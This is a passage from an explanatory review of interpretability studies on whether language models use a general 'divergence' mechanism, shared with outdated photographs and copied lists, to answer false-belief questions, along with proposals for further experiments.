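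In the stories, the right answer is the first place mentioned whenever Alice's belief or the photograph is out of date, so heads that only marked the first place could have produced the same results. Sahin and colleagues tested this possibility in programs by varying the position of the queried item. The heads' outputs differed mainly by whether the list was a copy or an alias, and hardly at all by position. Patching also worked about as well when the right answer was at the same point in both programs. This is good evidence against this explanation in code, but the stories had no equivalent check.

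In another set of programs, the heads responded to whether the whole list was a copy, rather than to whether the item in the question had changed. If they work the same way on stories, they may mark that Alice missed something, which is all the absence rule would require, without marking that she is wrong about the truck.

### How the signal might lead to an answer

Sahin and colleagues think the divergence signal works as a pointer that determines which part of the text later heads attend to. To test this, they took Qwen's activations just before the main retrieval layers and calculated the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories. Subtracting this difference from the activations on false-belief stories made the retrieval heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one, and adding it on true-belief stories did the reverse.

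The effect on Qwen's actual answers was smaller. Qwen switched to the other location on 5 per cent of the false-belief stories and 31 per cent of the true-belief ones. Undoing the change in the retrieval heads' queries reversed 21 and 58 per cent of the shift in Qwen's preferences, respectively. The pointer therefore explains at most part of the process, and Sahin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

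The pointer could work with the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found, in which a model retrieves a word by matching numbered characters and objects. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects the stored or the current value, and a lookback then retrieves the word. The directions that Steele and colleagues found for choosing between belief and reality may serve the same function as the divergence signal. But these experiments used different models and texts. The lookback experiments mainly used stories without false beliefs, while the stories by Sahin and colleagues include false beliefs but only one relevant believer, so the model doesn't need to match a belief to its owner. Testing the combined account would require tracing both steps in one model.

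### What the shared heads leave open

The belief and photograph tasks used three story templates, about the truck, a library book and a change of hair colour. Each character's information could go out of date only once, and there were only two candidate answers, so pointing to one is hard to distinguish from a general push away from the other. The researchers tested two models but ran the steering experiments only in Qwen. The stories are also regular enough that a model might solve them with a very abstract template. Sahin and colleagues state that their results don't rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs.

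Such circuits could also have escaped notice because all the patches changed activations at the last token, after the model had processed the whole story. By then it may already have worked out that Alice missed the move, and the experiments don't show how. Knowledge about minds would be most useful at that earlier stage, because a person can learn of a change in many ways, whereas what a photograph shows depends on when it was taken. In one version of the story about hair, Alice is avoiding her friends, so Jennifer doesn't know that Alice has dyed her hair violet. In the other, Alice phones Jennifer to tell her. A model could use knowledge about people to interpret the phone call and then pass the result to heads that also handle photographs and lists.

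### Whether beliefs and hints share components

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for mechanisms that language models use for both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, which means understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. Both abilities seem to involve minds, so a model with a general way of representing mental states should use it for both.

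Researchers gave 48 models 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. The models' average scores on the two types correlated at 0.68. Larger models tend to do better on all kinds of tests, so this correlation alone is weak evidence of a specific link between the two abilities. But after accounting for size and type of training, a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its results on two general language tests did.

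For the second part, the researchers adapted a method neuroscientists use to locate brain regions. They gave 20 models stories that involve mental states and control stories that don't, including some about outdated photographs and timetables. They selected the units (single numbers in a layer's output) that differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1 per cent of the total, then set them to zero and retested each model. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that showed no difference.

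Averaged over all the models, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind and pragmatic scores more than removing the control units did. Scores on the language tests did not reliably fall. The researchers had also predicted more harm to pragmatic reasoning than to general language ability, but the difference was not reliable. Only three of their eight ways of choosing units produced clearly more harm than the controls. One of the failures was especially puzzling because it used stories about irony and deceit, the subject closest to pragmatics.

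Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Units that respond differently to stories about people and stories about printed timetables may reflect the subject matter rather than beliefs. Removing some of the selected units harmed entity tracking, which is keeping track of objects as their situation changes, about as much as it harmed the other two abilities. The shared components may therefore help a model follow changing situations in general, which would agree with Sahin and colleagues' findings.

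### Whether a general mechanism counts against theory of mind

Critics take these results to show that a false-belief story tests something different in a model than in a child. A model that handles Alice's belief in the same way as a copied list has shown only that it can keep old and new information apart. Unlike a photograph, Alice wants tacos, goes looking for the truck and has reason to be surprised when the street is empty. Perner's distinction makes the argument more precise. Alice takes her belief to be true of the present, so she will act on it and give it up when she finds it is wrong. A model that treats her belief as an old snapshot could correctly predict where she will go and still be wrong about what she does when she arrives.

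Defenders can reply that theory of mind is an ability, and its definition doesn't require a separate mechanism. Researchers still dispute how far human belief reasoning has one, and Apperly and colleagues found that their patients who failed tasks about beliefs also failed tasks about photographs. If people rely on a shared mechanism too, finding one in a model would make the model more like them. The results also weaken the claim that models merely repeat familiar plots, because a memorised story about a missing object shouldn't need the same attention heads as a three-line program. Millière and Rathkopf propose judging a process by whether it is general and flexible, and by that standard it is an advantage that the mechanism works in many subjects.

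Defenders have the better argument, because an ability can count as theory of mind even if it uses general parts, though finding those parts doesn't show that the model has the ability. The same divergence signal could appear at the last token whether the model had tracked everything Alice saw and heard or had only registered that she drove away. It could also appear in a model that never combined her belief with what she wants. In the truck story, Alice always plans to come back for tacos, so the experiment can't show whether changing what she wants would change the prediction.

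### Experiments that would decide more

More characters and more places would make the test more demanding. Suppose a truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and then to Oak Street. Alice saw it only at Elm, while Carl followed it as far as Juniper. Both of their beliefs are out of date, so a signal that marks only whether a belief is out of date can't explain how a model answers correctly for each character. A researcher could copy the activations for Carl's belief into the question about Alice. If the answer changed to Juniper, the activations must carry something more specific, such as whose belief it is or which stage of the story it comes from. Changing the order of the characters and moves would help separate these possibilities.

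Tests with misleading messages would separate false beliefs from outdated ones. Alice might watch the truck move to Juniper and then hear from a friend, wrongly, that it has gone back to Elm. She will go to Elm because that is her latest information, but a model that only chooses between "what she saw" and "where it is" would answer Juniper either way. Sahin and colleagues say they haven't tested this kind of repeated update.

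They also propose testing nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks. These tests need a control that doesn't involve minds, such as questions about a photograph of a room where an older photograph hangs on the wall. If the same heads handled both kinds of nesting, the case for a general mechanism would be stronger. If switching off some heads worsened only the model's answers about Alice and Bob, that would be evidence for a mechanism specific to minds, provided the two sets of questions were equally hard.

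Qwen and Gemma answered at once, so the researchers could concentrate on one token. A newer reasoning model may work out what Alice knows at any point in hundreds of written steps, so researchers would have to patch its activations throughout them. They could also compare saved versions of one model from different stages of training to see whether the divergence heads appear while it learns to predict text or only when developers train it to follow instructions.
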